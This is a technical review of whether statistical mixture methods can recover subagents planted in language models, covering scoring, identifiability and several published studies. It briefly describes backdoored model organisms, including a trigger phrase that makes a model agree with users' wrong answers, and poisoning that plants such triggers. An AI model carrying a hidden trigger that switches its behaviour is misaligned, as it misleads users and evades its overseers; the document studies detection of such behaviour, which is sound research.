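# Testing whether statistical methods can find subagents planted in AI models

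## What is tested and how recovery is scored

A subagent is a part of a system's behaviour that follows its own stable preferences, distinct from those of the system's other parts. Some researchers describe large language models as collections of subagents, and look for them with statistical methods that social scientists use to sort people into groups. These methods take a record of choices and estimate how many groups there are, and the size and preferences of each. Nobody can check the result on an ordinary model, because nobody knows how many subagents the model has, if any. In a recovery test, experimenters therefore train a model to have a structure they have chosen, apply the method to its choices, and compare the result with that structure.

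### One set of preferences or several

Suppose an AI agent that writes software often has to choose between a safer and a faster way of doing a job, and over several hundred conversations it picks the safer way about half the time. It might have two sets of preferences, one that favors safety and governs some conversations, and another that favors speed and governs the rest. Or it might have a single set in which the weight on safety varies with the wording and the subject.

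To answer, an analyst needs a model of how preferences produce choices, and the usual one is random utility. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, carry it over from economics to language models. The utility of an option is a systematic part plus an error term, *U* = *V* + *ε*, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total, so the better option wins often but not always. A convenient assumption about the errors gives the logit formula for the chance of choosing option *i*:

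$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(w \cdot x_j)}$$

Here *x* lists the features of an option and *w* lists the weight the chooser puts on each feature. For example, suppose the safer of two options scores 1 on safety and 0 on speed, and the faster one scores 0 on safety and 1 on speed. A chooser with weight 3 on safety and 1 on speed takes the safer option 88% of the time. This falls to 12% if the weights are swapped and 50% if they are equal.

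If the agent has two sets of preferences, its overall behaviour is a finite mixture, a weighted sum over a fixed number of components:

$$P(i) = \sum_k \pi_k P_k(i)$$

Each *π* is the share of conversations that a component governs. If the weights drift instead, the sum becomes an integral over a smooth distribution *g* of weights, and economists call the result a mixed logit:

$$P(i) = \int P(i \mid w)\, g(w)\, dw$$

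The two descriptions are closely related. McFadden and Train (2000) point out in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that a mixed logit whose distribution is confined to a finite number of points is a latent class model, a finite mixture with one logit per class. The dispute over subagents is therefore about whether *g* is concentrated in a few separate clusters or spread continuously.

A simple tally of choices cannot distinguish a mixture of subagents from a single chooser. An even mixture of the cautious and the hurried chooser takes the safer option half the time, and so does a single chooser with equal weights. Repeated choices within one context carry more information. A context is one conversation or episode, and analysts assume that the active disposition does not change within it. When analysts ask the same question twice in each context, the single chooser with equal weights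 gives matching answers 50% of the time and the mixture 79%. But a smooth spread of weights with the right width also gives 79%, and in this symmetrical example it takes at least four answers per context to tell the spread from the mixture. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate reasoning in language models, makes the general point that no estimator can separate two mixtures with the same observable behaviour.

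All this assumes that subagents take turns, but they might instead make each choice jointly. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat subagents as probability distributions over outcomes and compare two ways of pooling them. Linear pooling is the finite mixture above, which they liken to a random dictatorship because a single member decides each choice. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the members' distributions together, each raised to a power that reflects its influence, which is equivalent to adding up their utilities weighted by influence. Pooling the cautious and the hurried chooser this way, with equal influence, gives one logit with weights 2 and 2. The choices then show no trace of two classes, so a method that reported two would be wrong.

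Mixture methods can find only subagents that take turns. This is awkward for the whole programme, because Lee and colleagues build their theory on logarithmic pooling, in which subagents act together. They prove that under linear pooling no combination can make one member better off without making another worse off. *Why Not Subagents?* recalls and then revises an older argument in which subagents also act together, as a market or a committee. Finding subagents that take turns is still enough under the definition at the start of this section, which counts a preference as a subagent only if it governs some stretch of behaviour by itself.

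### Fitting classes and counting them

Latent class analysis is the form of finite mixture model that survey researchers use. It supposes that every context belongs to one of *K* unobserved classes, each with its own probability for each answer. Its central assumption is local independence, which means that once the class is known, one answer gives no further information about another. Within a class, the probability of a sequence of answers is therefore the product of the separate probabilities, and class membership has to account for every association in the data.

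The latent class model assumes that a respondent's answers are independent of one another once the respondent's class is known. Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, call this a possibly strong assumption for people who answer a series of survey questions. It is probably stronger for a language model, which reads its own earlier answers in the conversation and may repeat itself for that reason alone. The fitting procedure would then have to add spurious classes to account for the repetition.

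Analysts usually estimate the model by expectation-maximisation. They start with a guess at the size and preferences of each class, then compute the probability that each context belongs to each class. Suppose a cautious class and a hurried class are equally large and choose the safer option with probability 0.88 and 0.12 respectively. If the agent chose safe, safe, fast in one context, the cautious class would produce that sequence with probability 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.093, and the hurried class with probability about 0.013. By Bayes' rule, the context then belongs to the cautious class with probability 0.88. Analysts next re-estimate the sizes and preferences, counting 0.88 of this context towards the cautious class and 0.12 towards the hurried class. They repeat the two steps until the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model, stops rising.

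The likelihood has many local peaks, so the fitting algorithm can stop at one that isn't the highest. The usual remedy is to start from many random guesses and see how often the best peak comes up again. *Advancing clustering methods in physics education research* (2025) reports an example with 567 respondents. With two classes, 96 of the 98 runs that converged reached the same best likelihood, but with five classes only 1 of 37 did.

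Choosing *K* is harder than fitting a given *K*, because an extra class almost always raises the likelihood. The most common rule is to take the number of classes with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which charges for every parameter:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2 \ln L + p \ln n$$

*L* is the likelihood, *p* the number of parameters and *n* the sample size. In the physics education data, the log-likelihood improves with each added class, from one to seven. BIC is about 7,762 for one class, 7,467 for two, 7,454 for three and 7,503 for four, and it keeps rising after that, so it selects three classes. The Akaike criterion, which adds a penalty of 2 per parameter regardless of sample size, falls until six classes, so it selects twice as many as BIC from the same fits.

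The analyst can use a likelihood ratio test to check whether adding a class improves the fit by more than chance would. The textbook version does not work here because, as Greene and Hensher note, setting a class's coefficients to zero does not reduce the number of classes. Instead, the analyst can use a bootstrap version, which involves simulating many datasets from the fitted model with one class fewer, fitting both models to each, and counting how often the simulated gain is at least as large as the real one. Another option is held-out prediction, in which the analyst fits the model to part of the data and scores it on the rest, where classes that only fit noise should do badly.

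The number of questions also limits how many classes can be recovered. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would fix its parameters uniquely, apart from the naming of the classes. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) used five yes-or-no indicators, which allow 32 answer patterns and hence 31 free proportions. A six-class model would have 35 parameters (30 answer probabilities and five free class sizes), more than the 31 proportions can determine, so it would not be identifiable with any amount of data of that form.

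### Why a better fit is weak evidence

Greene and Hensher fitted both rival descriptions, a mixed logit and a model with three latent classes, to the same choices. The data came from 274 New Zealand drivers, each of whom chose among three hypothetical roads sixteen times. The mixed logit reached a log-likelihood of −3,594.6 and the latent class model −3,532.9, compared with −4,095.2 for a single logit. Drivers clearly differ from one another, but the results don't settle whether they fall into three kinds. Greene and Hensher called the comparison between the two richer models inconclusive.

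BIC does not settle which model is better, because the result depends on what *n* counts. The mixed logit has 7 free parameters and the latent class model has 23. The mixed logit has the better BIC by about 11 points if *n* is the number of choices (4,384), but the latent class model is better by about 34 if *n* is the number of drivers. Anyone who fits these models to an AI system must also decide whether to count choices or contexts.

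A more fundamental problem is that latent class models are so flexible that a few classes will often fit well whether or not they correspond to anything separate. McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired, and they cite simulations in which a few latent classes captured quite complex variation in taste. Greene's lecture slides, *Discrete Choice Modeling*, give two interpretations of latent classes, as a real partition of the population or as a discrete approximation to a continuous distribution. Held-out prediction cannot distinguish between them, because a good approximation also predicts well.

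Work on language models has so far assumed either that a model has one set of preferences or that it has several. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits one logit to a model's choices among hotel rooms and rules out a mixed logit on the ground that a single model is not a population. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fits a mixture of rankings, finds that it often predicts better than one ranking, and takes this as a sign of plural preferences. However, the paper claims only that models behave "as if" they had plural preferences, and it notes that its components "lack independent validation".

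### What planting adds

This kind of validation needs a model organism, a model that experimenters have trained to have a known property so that they can test methods on it. Here the property is a planted disposition, which is a deliberately added behaviour or preference. Three kinds of model organism matter for subagents, and the correct answer is not the same for all three.

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a feature that switches it to the planted behaviour. The correct answer is two classes, with sizes that match the shares of contexts with and without the trigger. A two-persona model has learned to act as either of two characters, and the correct answer is again two classes, provided each context calls up only one character. For a model trained on several rewards, the correct answer depends on how the experimenters combined them. A blended reward,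 which is a weighted sum of several reward functions, should give a single class with intermediate preferences. An alternating reward, which scores each episode with only one of the functions, should give separate classes only if the model can infer from the context which function applies. Otherwise, its best policy is the same compromise as under the blended reward. The blended case is essential because a method that always reported two classes would pass the first two tests.

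Experimenters also have to confirm that the planting worked. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities and ignores the user's wrong suggestions, unless the prompt opens with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with them. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model follows the wrong suggestion, and it should be close to 1. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts the model answers correctly. It is about 0.88 for these models, and the backdoor should leave it unchanged.

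Both numbers matter because training on poisoned examples doesn't always plant a working backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained only on a small set of poisoned examples may fail to learn the backdoor, while mixing the same examples with clean ones can plant it reliably. If the trigger works only occasionally, a method that finds one class may be right and the supposed ground truth wrong.

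### The scores

In a hypothetical test, an analyst takes 100 contexts from a backdoored model, 20 with the trigger and 80 without. The analyst hides the trigger from the method, fits a latent class model, and assigns each context to its most probable class. The method finds three classes.

| | Reported A | Reported B | Reported C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
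| Trigger absent | 0 | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 50 | 32 | 100 |

The method reports three classes where two were planted, an error of +1. The labels are arbitrary, so the analyst must match reported classes to planted ones before computing the other scores. A matches the class for triggered contexts, B matches the class for the rest, and C has no match. The planted class weights are 0.20 and 0.80, and the reported weights are 0.18 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.32 for C. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.32, so about a third of the total weight is assigned to the wrong class.

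The adjusted Rand index measures how well the two groupings agree, without matching the groups in one to the groups in the other. It works on the 4,950 pairs of contexts. The planted grouping puts 3,350 pairs together and the reported grouping puts 1,874 together, with 1,778 pairs in common. Both groupings keep another 1,504 pairs apart. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, (1,778 + 1,504) / 4,950, or 0.66. This score does not show good recovery, because a method that lumps all 100 contexts into one class gets 0.68.

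The adjustment removes agreement due to chance. *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size* (2020) gives it as

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{RI - E[RI]}{1 - E[RI]}$$

where *E*[*RI*] is the value to expect from random groupings with the same class sizes. In terms of pairs, chance alone would put 3,350 × 1,874 / 4,950 of them, about 1,268, together in both groupings. The ceiling is the average of 3,350 and 1,874, which is 2,612. So the index is (1,778 − 1,268) / (2,612 − 1,268), or 0.38, and the method that lumps everything together gets exactly 0. Identical groupings score 1.

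A score of 0.38 looks low for a method that caught 18 of the 20 triggered contexts with no false alarms. Nearly all of the loss comes from splitting the ordinary contexts in two, and merging B with C raises the index to 0.91. The index also fails when the correct answer is a single class, as with a blended reward. Any split then scores 0, whether it separates a few contexts or half of them, and the score for the correct answer is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

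Two error rates, calculated over many fits, provide the missing information. The rate of spurious classes is the share of fits in which the method reports a class where nothing separate existed, like C in the table. The rate of merged classes is the share in which it reports two or more planted classes as one. A stricter rule for adding classes lowers the first rate and raises the second, so either rate means little without the other.

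The last score measures how well the method recovered a class's preferences, using the correlation across options between the class's planted and recovered utilities. Correlation ignores overall scale, which is sensible because a logit cannot distinguish strong preferences from small errors. But it overstates a method's success when the planted classes are similar. If two planted sets of utilities correlate at 0.9, as those of two personas who disagree on only a few questions might, a single merged class with their average utilities correlates at 0.97 with each.

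### Tests that exist

The complete test would be to plant classes in a language model, then fit a mixture or latent-class model to its choices. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Chawla and colleagues come closest on the statistical side. They checked recovery on data simulated from their own equations, with one, two, three and five components, and then applied the method to seven language models whose true structure is unknown.

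Other studies also plant a structure but use a different method or target. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) gave language models personas through their prompts and trained a classifier to identify which persona had produced a text. For Gemma, the classifier was right 50.8% of the time, 22 times the rate of guessing. Personas evidently have a strong effect on text, but the classifier learned from labelled examples, whereas latent class analysis has to work without labels.

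*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) runs a blind test on transformers, the type of network behind language models, each built with one of four known internal layouts. Of twelve networks that lacked the "shared" layout, the method wrongly identified one as having it. The layouts concern how information travels inside the network and do not involve preferences.

*LLMSurgeon* (2026) uses a model's output to estimate the mix of texts in its training data, for models whose true proportions are on record. For broad categories, the estimates track the true proportions almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.99). For fine ones, such as C versus C++ code, *R*² drops to 0.01. A method that looks for personas in a model's choices could have the same trouble telling two similar personas apart, although training data are not preferences.

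## A mixture of rankings fitted to language model choices

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight language models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, to choose between two items at a time. Each of four tasks had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. Two tasks required value judgements about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The other two tasks had correct answers, and the models had to choose the US city with more people or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life.

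The researchers presented every pair in both orders under four prompts, which used two wordings of the question, each with and without a role such as professional comedian. They sampled answers repeatedly in each of these eight conditions, at each language model's default temperature (a setting for how random its answers are). They pooled the answers and counted how often each item beat each other item. Every query contained a single comparison, so the data cannot show whether one disposition stays active over several choices, which the definition of a subagent requires.

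### Testing for a single ranking

Before fitting a mixture, the researchers tested whether one ranking plus random error could have produced the choices. The test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If *p* with subscripts *ij* is the probability of choosing item *i* over item *j*, the condition is

$$p_{ij} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{and}\ p_{jk} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \ \Rightarrow\ p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk})$$

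A chooser who gives each item a fixed score, and makes the same kind of independent error about every item, always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. The score gap between the first and third items is at least as wide as the gap between either adjacent pair, and a wider gap makes the better item win more often. So a language model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the deficit is 0.2. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. A cycle, in which C usually beats A, violates both conditions.

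To find out how many deficits sampling error alone would produce, Chawla and colleagues fitted a rising curve that predicts each result from the difference between the two items' overall win rates, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. In nearly every combination of language model and task, the average deficit was larger than the simulations could explain. This held when they repeated the test within each prompt and presentation order. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

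These controls did not cover the random letters that labelled the items. The procedure as printed draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for all eight conditions. A language model biased towards certain letters would therefore favour one item in some pairs because of its letter, and this would look like intransitivity.

Even without that problem, the test rules out less than it may seem to, because it assumes that errors are independent and equally large for every item. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses a Thurstonian model, a common alternative that gives each option its own average utility and spread. One option with a very wide spread is enough to break strong transitivity, because any comparison with it is close to 50/50.

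Correlated errors have the same effect. Suppose two jokes are puns, one slightly better than the other, and a third is a long story. If a language model's preference for puns varies from one query to the next, the variation affects both puns equally and cancels out when the model compares them. The better pun might then beat the worse one 98% of the time, while the worse pun beats the story 54% of the time and the better pun beats it 62% of the time. Strong transitivity requires the better pun to beat the story at least 98% of the time. This violation occurs even though the average ranking never changes, and the preference for puns can vary smoothly, with no separate classes.

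Smooth variation can even produce a cycle. Suppose utility depends on two features, and the weights on them are spread evenly over an equilateral triangle centred on zero. A line through the centre, parallel to one side, leaves 5/9 of the triangle's area next to that side. Three items can differ so that each pairwise comparison divides the triangle along a different one of these lines, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 56% of the time, although the weights form no clusters. Intransitivity is therefore evidence against one fixed ranking, but it doesn't favour a few rankings over a continuous spread. Chawla and colleagues partly acknowledge this, listing as a limitation that they cannot separate correlated noise from multiple components.

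### The mixture and its component count

The explanation they pursue comes from voting theory. If a third of voters rank three candidates ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by two to one, although every voter is consistent. The fitted model replaces the voters with components:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})}} \right]$$

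The fraction on the right is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit formula for two options with a separate score *θ* for each item. Component *k* accounts for a share *π* of comparisons and has its own 50 scores. With probability *α*, the choice is a coin flip that doesn't depend on the scores. The researchers added this term because language models often decline a hard choice or state that they are picking at random. With a score gap of 3, the higher-scoring item wins 95% of the time when *α* is 0 and 86% when *α* is 0.2.

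The mixture uses a Dirichlet process prior instead of a rule for choosing the number of components. The prior gives the first component a random fraction of the total weight, the second a random fraction of what is left, and so on, up to a limit of five components. A concentration parameter, *γ*, controls how quickly the remaining weight shrinks. Without the limit, the expected number of components after *m* comparisons is roughly *γ* ln(1 + *m*/*γ*). For 100,000 comparisons, that is 1.4 components if *γ* is 0.1 and 6.1 if it is 0.5, so the prior favors some numbers of components over others, depending on *γ*.

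The result is an effective component count, calculated from the weights:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\Big)$$

Two equally weighted components give a count of 2, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 1.38. A backdoor that governed 1% of choices would give only 1.06, so a rare subagent would barely raise the count above 1. The count also ignores how much the components differ, so two equally weighted components with almost the same ranking still count as two.

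### The recovery study

With five components the mixture has 254 free parameters, and Chawla and colleagues warn that it may not be identifiable. They therefore ran a recovery test on simulated choices and varied three properties of the data:

- the number of components, which was 1, 2, 3 or 5
- the correlation between the components' scores, from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2
- the average coin-flip rate, which was 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 or 0.90

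They fitted the data with *γ* at 0.1 and 0.5, and repeated every combination on three independent datasets. The correlation matters because components that agree on most items are hard to tell apart.

The fit recovered the true components well over most of the grid. In an example with one true component, the estimated scores had a correlation of 1.00 with the true scores and a typical error of 0.01. With five components, the correlation was 0.95 and the typical error was 0.31. Most of that error came from the two smallest components, which govern too few comparisons to estimate their scores precisely. The fit recovered the weights of all five accurately but consistently underestimated their coin-flip rates.

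The method failed when there were many components with highly correlated scores. It also failed when the coin-flip rate was high, regardless of the number of components. The paper's main text gives four components as the limit of reliable recovery, but the grid contains no four-component case, so the evidence extends only to three.

The study does not report how often the method found spurious classes or merged real ones. The correlation cannot replace these error rates, because it covers only as many components as the simulation contained. If the fit added a small spurious component to data with one true ranking, the correlation could still be 1.00. The researchers also compared the estimated weights with the true ones, and these would match less closely in such a case.

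A larger gap is that the simulated data all came from the mixture's own equations and did not include smoothly varying preferences, correlated errors or a bias towards certain letters. The study therefore does not show how many components the method would report for data with these features.

### Counts for real language models

The table gives the effective component count for each language model and task. An asterisk marks a fit where the sampling algorithm converged poorly.

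| Language model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

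The fit was limited to five components, so counts such as 4.89 and 4.86 mean that it used nearly all of them. The true number could be higher, or the choices might not come from discrete components at all.

Some of the components make sense. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas and got three components, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest favors saving children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The second favors saving doctors and executives instead. The mixture fitted to Gemma 4 31B's choices has a single component, which resembles the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68). The two components for Gemma 3 12B resemble neither human pattern, and one of them favors saving a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller.

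The component counts do not track the intransitivity that motivated the mixture. Eight of the 28 fits have a count of 1.00, even though those eight combinations all failed the test for a single ranking. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives and DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas have almost the same excess deficit, 0.077 and 0.078, but the first has one component and the second has nearly five. So in some cases the method leaves large violations unexplained.

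The held-out comparison gives the mixture better support. The researchers held out each fifth of the pairs in turn and measured the squared error of the predictions. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without the coin-flip term. Where it did better, it must have captured something about the items themselves. A bias towards certain letters can't explain the gains, because the letters drawn for one pair carry no information about another.

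However, the gains were mostly in the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and were small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the fits for those two tasks having close to one component, but by their own counts, five language models exceed 1.6 components on jokes and four exceed 2 on city populations. In those fits, the extra components seem to add little to prediction. The comparison also omits the most relevant alternative, a model with continuously varying preferences.

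### Several rankings of the same facts

OLMo 3 7B needs almost five components to rank cities by population. City sizes are a matter of fact, so different values are an unlikely explanation. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but in the fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components with a combined weight of 41% rank it third, while the largest component ranks it 41st out of 50. Among triples of cities that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. Qwen 2.5 14B shows the same pattern for Louisville.

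The researchers interpret the components as plural values in moral dilemmas and jokes, and as confusion in the factual tasks. The method produces the same kind of output in both cases, so the interpretation is based on what the questions were about.

The factual tasks are the closest thing in the study to a negative control for subagents, yet the method often fits several components to them. The component count is above 1.5 in 8 of the 14 factual fits and 11 of the 14 fits for value judgements. The average count is 2.0 for jokes, 2.3 for city populations, 2.4 for isotope half-lives and 2.8 for moral dilemmas. If confusion about half-lives can produce more components than taste in jokes, a high count on a moral task is weak evidence of competing values, because a language model could be just as confused about particular dilemmas as about Denver's population.

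A component that ranks Denver differently would be a subagent with different beliefs only if it also determined other answers, so that contexts in which Denver ranks third also had other characteristic errors. The pooled counts don't show whether this happens.

The Denver result also suggests that the real data differ from the simulated data. The prior gives the difference between two items' scores a standard deviation of 1, but Denver's score varies by about 25 units across the components for DeepSeek-R1 14B. If the simulated scores were on the same scale as the prior, the recovery study did not test preferences this extreme.

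### Whether any mixture of rankings fits

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for a mixture without assuming how many components it had. They asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation, six levels of severity and both presentation orders. This gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons. They read the choice probabilities from the first word-piece of each answer, which avoids sampling error.

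Their general random utility model allows the utilities of the seven items to follow any joint distribution, including a continuous or correlated one. Each draw from the distribution puts the items in some order, so the model is equivalent to a mixture over all 5,040 possible rankings. It allows some cycles, such as *x* beating *y* and *y* beating *z* 60% of the time each while *x* beats *z* only 40% of the time. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted and a smooth spread of preferences are both special cases of the model. A good fit therefore could not distinguish subagents from a smooth spread of preferences, but a poor fit counts against both.

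Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings, while 36 fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that the higher-ranked item won at least half the time. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a mixture, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no individual set that did. Sets that don't fit a mixture can average to one that does, whereas sets that all fit must have an average that fits, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture.

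This is a problem for the component counts because Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled over four prompts, two of which assigned a role, and changing the prompt can change a ranking a great deal. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked language models to choose between films. Rankings from three ways of asking for a preference had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, but their correlation with a ranking of films to recommend to a general audience was only about 0.3. Pooling answers to a preference prompt and the recommendation prompt would produce two rankings that the experimenters had introduced. Chawla and colleagues could check for this by fitting the mixture to each prompt's answers separately, as they did when they tested transitivity.

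The 47 failures are also inconclusive. Each set used one presentation order, and a tendency to favour the first option can break the conditions for a mixture. Averaging the two orders partly cancels that tendency but may introduce another distortion. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. The language models also answered without reasoning first, whereas some in the earlier study reasoned before choosing.

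An earlier experiment was more favourable to mixtures. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choices between simple gambles, in six formats. They found substantial evidence against a mixture of rankings in only 10 of 300 combinations, and the mixture was usually the better of the two transitive models they compared. But a mixture of this kind includes, as special cases, a single noisy ranking and even pure coin-flipping, which results if every ranking is as likely as its reverse, so the good fit does not show that these language models had several sets of preferences.

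### Single rankings that predict well

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, conclude that a single coherent ranking describes language models' choices well. They tested seven models and fitted one Thurstonian utility ranking per model in each of four domains. The rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest of the 28 results was 0.889.

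The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhou and Ackerman used different language models and set the temperature to 0, so each one gave its most probable answer. If two dispositions favoured opposite answers with weights of 60% and 40%, the minority answer would rarely or never appear. Accuracy also doesn't reflect uncertainty, because it counts only whether the ranking favours the right option. If a language model picks an option 60% of the time and the ranking predicts 95%, the prediction counts as correct under accuracy but clearly wrong under squared error.

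The questions were also easier to rank. Three of the four domains involved saving different numbers of people or animals, and almost any sensible chooser prefers to save more of the same group. Fitted utility almost always rose with the number saved. The fourth domain, political policies, has no such order, but accuracy there was still 0.921. Zhou and Ackerman held out 5% of pairs, compared with 20% in the mixture study. They did not fit a mixture, which might have predicted even better.

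Jee and Shaw's film study also used one ranking and a temperature of 0, but accuracy on held-out pairs was only 0.689 to 0.830. They deliberately chose many closely matched films, which are harder to predict. Cycles made up 3.8% to 12.7% of triples, fewer than the 16.1% to 19.9% expected from a single noisy Bradley–Terry ranking. Chawla and colleagues, by contrast, found more intransitivity than one ranking would produce. Temperature probably accounts for some of the difference, since nearly deterministic answers contain much less noise than the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

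A ranking that predicts a language model's choices well may not govern its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman told language models that a good essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation would bring about a particular outcome. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models directly to try harder did improve their work. The same doubt applies to each ranking in a mixture, because a subagent's preferences should affect what the system does as well as which of two options it names.

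## Why choice counts alone may not separate two classes from one

Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to win rates, which do not record which answers came from the same context. Without that information, two planted classes can produce exactly the same data as a single class. If a method merges the two classes for this reason, a larger sample of the same kind will not correct the error.

### Strict and generic identifiability

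A mixture is strictly identifiable if unlimited data would fix its parameters whatever their true values, and generically identifiable if this holds for almost all values. The exceptions then have measure zero, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. The line contains infinitely many points, but a point chosen at random from the sheet has zero probability of landing on it. In their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that a mixture can be generically identifiable without being strictly identifiable.

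Counting parameters is a first check. A Bradley–Terry ranking of *n* items depends only on the differences between scores, so the analyst can fix one score at zero and estimate the other *n* − 1. Two rankings and a mixing weight therefore have 2*n* − 1 unknowns. The data provide one win probability for each pair of items, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in all.

| Items | Unknowns | Pair probabilities |
|---|---|---|
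| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 99 | 1,225 |

With three or four items there are more unknowns than equations, so many different mixtures fit the data perfectly. By the same count, more classes need more items, at least seven for three rankings and at least eleven for five.

Having enough equations is necessary but not sufficient, because nonlinear equations can have several separate solutions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry rankings is generically identifiable with five or more items, even when the mixing weight is unknown. Their proof turns the win probabilities into polynomial equations and uses algebra software to check that one five-item example has a single solution, apart from swapping the two classes. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result to almost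 all parameter values. Each further item adds two unknown scores, and its comparisons with the earlier items give linear equations that almost always determine both.

The theorem covers only two rankings. Fang and colleagues cite no equivalent for three or more, and say that many questions about these mixtures remain open. *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences* (2023) considers comparisons that return a noisy score difference, which is more informative than just a winner. Even with this extra information, it gives an example with three equally weighted classes that pairwise comparisons cannot identify. So no known theorem guarantees that pooled counts determine a mixture of three to five rankings, and many of the fits to real language models contained that many.

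Longer rankings carry more information because one class produces the whole list, so the analyst knows that several comparisons belong together. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole lists by treating each list as a series of choices, first of the top item and then of each next item from those that remain. Fang and colleagues report that when every list contains all *n* items, a mixture is not strictly identifiable once the number of classes reaches (*n* + 1)/2. But for six or more items, it is generically identifiable up to a limit that grows very fast with *n*, and lists of ten items can support 24 classes.

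### Exceptions that experimenters might plant

Zhang and colleagues regard the exceptions as special cases that practitioners can reasonably expect to avoid. This expectation is less safe in a recovery test, because experimenters choose the parameters themselves and are likely to choose symmetrical ones.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which half the choices come from a class that likes items 1 and 2 more than the rest, and half from a class that likes them less than the rest by the same amount. In a second mixture, one class likes item 1 and dislikes item 2, and the other does the reverse. Both mixtures give every pair a win probability of exactly 0.5, as does a single class that is indifferent between all the items.

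The same thing happens with any two exactly opposed rankings of equal weight, regardless of the number of items. If one class prefers A to B by some amount and the other prefers B to A by the same amount, their win probabilities average 0.5. The cautious and hurried choosers described earlier would cancel out on any menu where each gain in safety comes with an equal loss of speed. Planting two opposite personas in equal shares is an obvious design, but it could make them undetectable by a method that uses pooled counts.

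Unequal shares do not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a share *π* of choices, more than half, comes from the first of two opposed rankings, and *σ*(*d*) is the probability that this ranking favours A when the score gap is *d*. The pooled win probability is

$$\pi\,\sigma(d) + (1-\pi)\,\sigma(-d) = (1-\pi) + (2\pi - 1)\,\sigma(d)$$

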